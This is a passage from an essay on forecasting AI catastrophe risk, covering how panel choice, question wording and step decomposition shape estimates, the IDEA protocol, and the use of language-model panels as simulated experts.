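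The choice of panelists affects estimates most when the outcome is extreme. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists' estimate of the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters'. On LEAP's 50-death question, specialists and superforecasters gave similar estimates, with the superforecasters higher at 70%. Both groups can reason about smaller disasters from precedents in other technologies. For the deaths of 800 million people, they have to rely on general views about how the world works, and those views differ.

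Readers can easily miss such differences when one study quotes another. Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's forecasters estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, but that was the specialists' figure, and the superforecasters' was about an eighth of it. They also describe their own estimates as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". By that standard, an estimate of 21.5% would be consistent with a platform figure of 2.2%.

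### What the wording does

Survey forecasts can change with the wording of the question, even when the outcome is the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and co-authors) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some participants estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates should be close because occupations consist of tasks, but they are 69 years apart.

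The survey also asked about extinction in several ways. Respondents asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16%. Those asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Different people answered the two versions, so some of the gap may be chance, but naming a vivid cause may also have made the outcome seem more likely.

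The format of the answer can affect people's estimates. *Forecasting Existential Risks* describes a test in which members of the public put the risk of extinction at a few per cent when they had to enter a percentage. Those who answered in odds, after seeing examples such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike, gave a median below one in a million. Someone who believes a risk is tiny may well enter 1 when asked for a percentage.

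Grace's respondents gave inconsistent answers even though they were specialists, who are probably less easily swayed than the public. Only about 15% of the researchers she contacted replied. They did not see one another's answers or reasons, so an organiser can estimate their collective knowledge only from the mean or median. Randomly varying a question's wording at least shows how much the wording matters, but the headline figures from LEAP and the MIT study come with no such test.

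### Splitting a risk into steps

An expert estimating the probability of "a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities" has to imagine every route to disaster and add up their chances. Risk modellers instead take one route and divide it into steps that experts can estimate separately. For the hospital attack, the steps might be that criminals get into the network, spread through it unnoticed and disable the backups, and that the hospital then has to close. Experts estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded.

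If each of the four steps has a 0.5 chance of success, an attempt succeeds 6.3% of the time. If the experts put every step 0.1 too high, the estimate becomes 13%, so small errors in the same direction can double it. But splitting the estimate into steps lets anyone who disagrees with the total say which step they would change. A security engineer who knows how hospitals store backups can correct that step and leave the others alone.

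Many such projects use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Victoria Hemming and co-authors set out in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (2018). Each expert first privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator then shows everybody the anonymous answers, and the group discusses what the question means and what evidence each person has. The experts revise their estimates in private, without having to agree, and the facilitator averages them. Unlike members of a classic Delphi panel, the experts talk to one another, which would help settle disagreements like the one among the MIT experts over what counted as harm.

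IDEA has been tested better than most methods. Its developers took part in the IARPA tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, where they could score forecasts of geopolitical events, and they found that estimates tended to improve after the discussion. It is harder to say whether IDEA works as well for attack steps, because a step's success rate can't be determined from a single event.

In 2025 the research group SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Human experts in a Delphi study, and language models playing experts, estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The estimates depend on how well an AI system scores on hacking benchmarks, so the modellers can update them when a better system appears. The link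 between benchmarks and real attacks is the weak point, because the experts have little data on whether a system that solves a set exercise would help a gang inside a hospital's network.

### Language models as panellists

Large risk models need hundreds of estimates, which is more than most specialists have time to give. Lorenz and Fritz's Scalable Delphi therefore replaces the specialists with language models, which cuts the process from months to minutes. Each copy of the model plays a different kind of expert, gives an estimate with reasons, sees the others' reasons and revises.

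Since nobody knows the true values of most risk quantities, Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels for three things a good panel should achieve. First, the panels predicted results on three hacking benchmarks, and their predictions correlated with the real results at 0.87 to 0.95. Second, their estimates improved as they received more evidence. Third, their estimates of cyber risk were close to those of human panels, and in one comparison a simulated panel was closer to a human panel than two human panels were to each other.

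This is encouraging, but each test has a gap. A correlation shows that the models can rank tasks by difficulty, but a panel whose answers were all exactly twice as high as they should be would still have a correlation of 1. Agreement with human experts is only as informative as the experts are accurate, and the last comparison shows that two human panels can differ considerably. The personas also share one model's knowledge, so ten of them may be little better than one. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), choosing good AI forecasters did more than adding extra ones. The ten best bots on Metaculus tied with the professional forecasters, but a team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points per question behind the professionals.

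Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook has published the median catastrophe forecast of four leading AI models, using LEAP's threshold of a tenth of humanity. The first estimates were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, all higher than the LEAP experts' figures of 0.3%, 2% and 5%. For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Because the median was 6%, the other two models must both have given at least 4.5%, so Opus 5 was the outlier.

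An automated panel can answer the same question every day, for many thresholds and dates. It can also show how its forecasts depend on AI progress. Under the assumption that AI would improve faster than expected over the next six months (at the 75th percentile of the models' own forecasts), their estimated risk of a catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high.

The institute argues that these numbers can be trusted because AI systems have caught up with superforecasters on questions whose outcomes are now known. The same inference failed among people in the 2022 tournament, where short-run accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about 2100. Published estimates by LEAP and others may also have influenced the four models, in which case any agreement with those estimates is not independent support.

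In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) regards the success of AI forecasters on ordinary questions as settled and asks how quickly it fades on unusual ones. His list of unusual questions begins with conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Risk models consist almost entirely of conditional questions. Forecasters must estimate each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps worked, and most attacks don't get far enough to show what that chance is.
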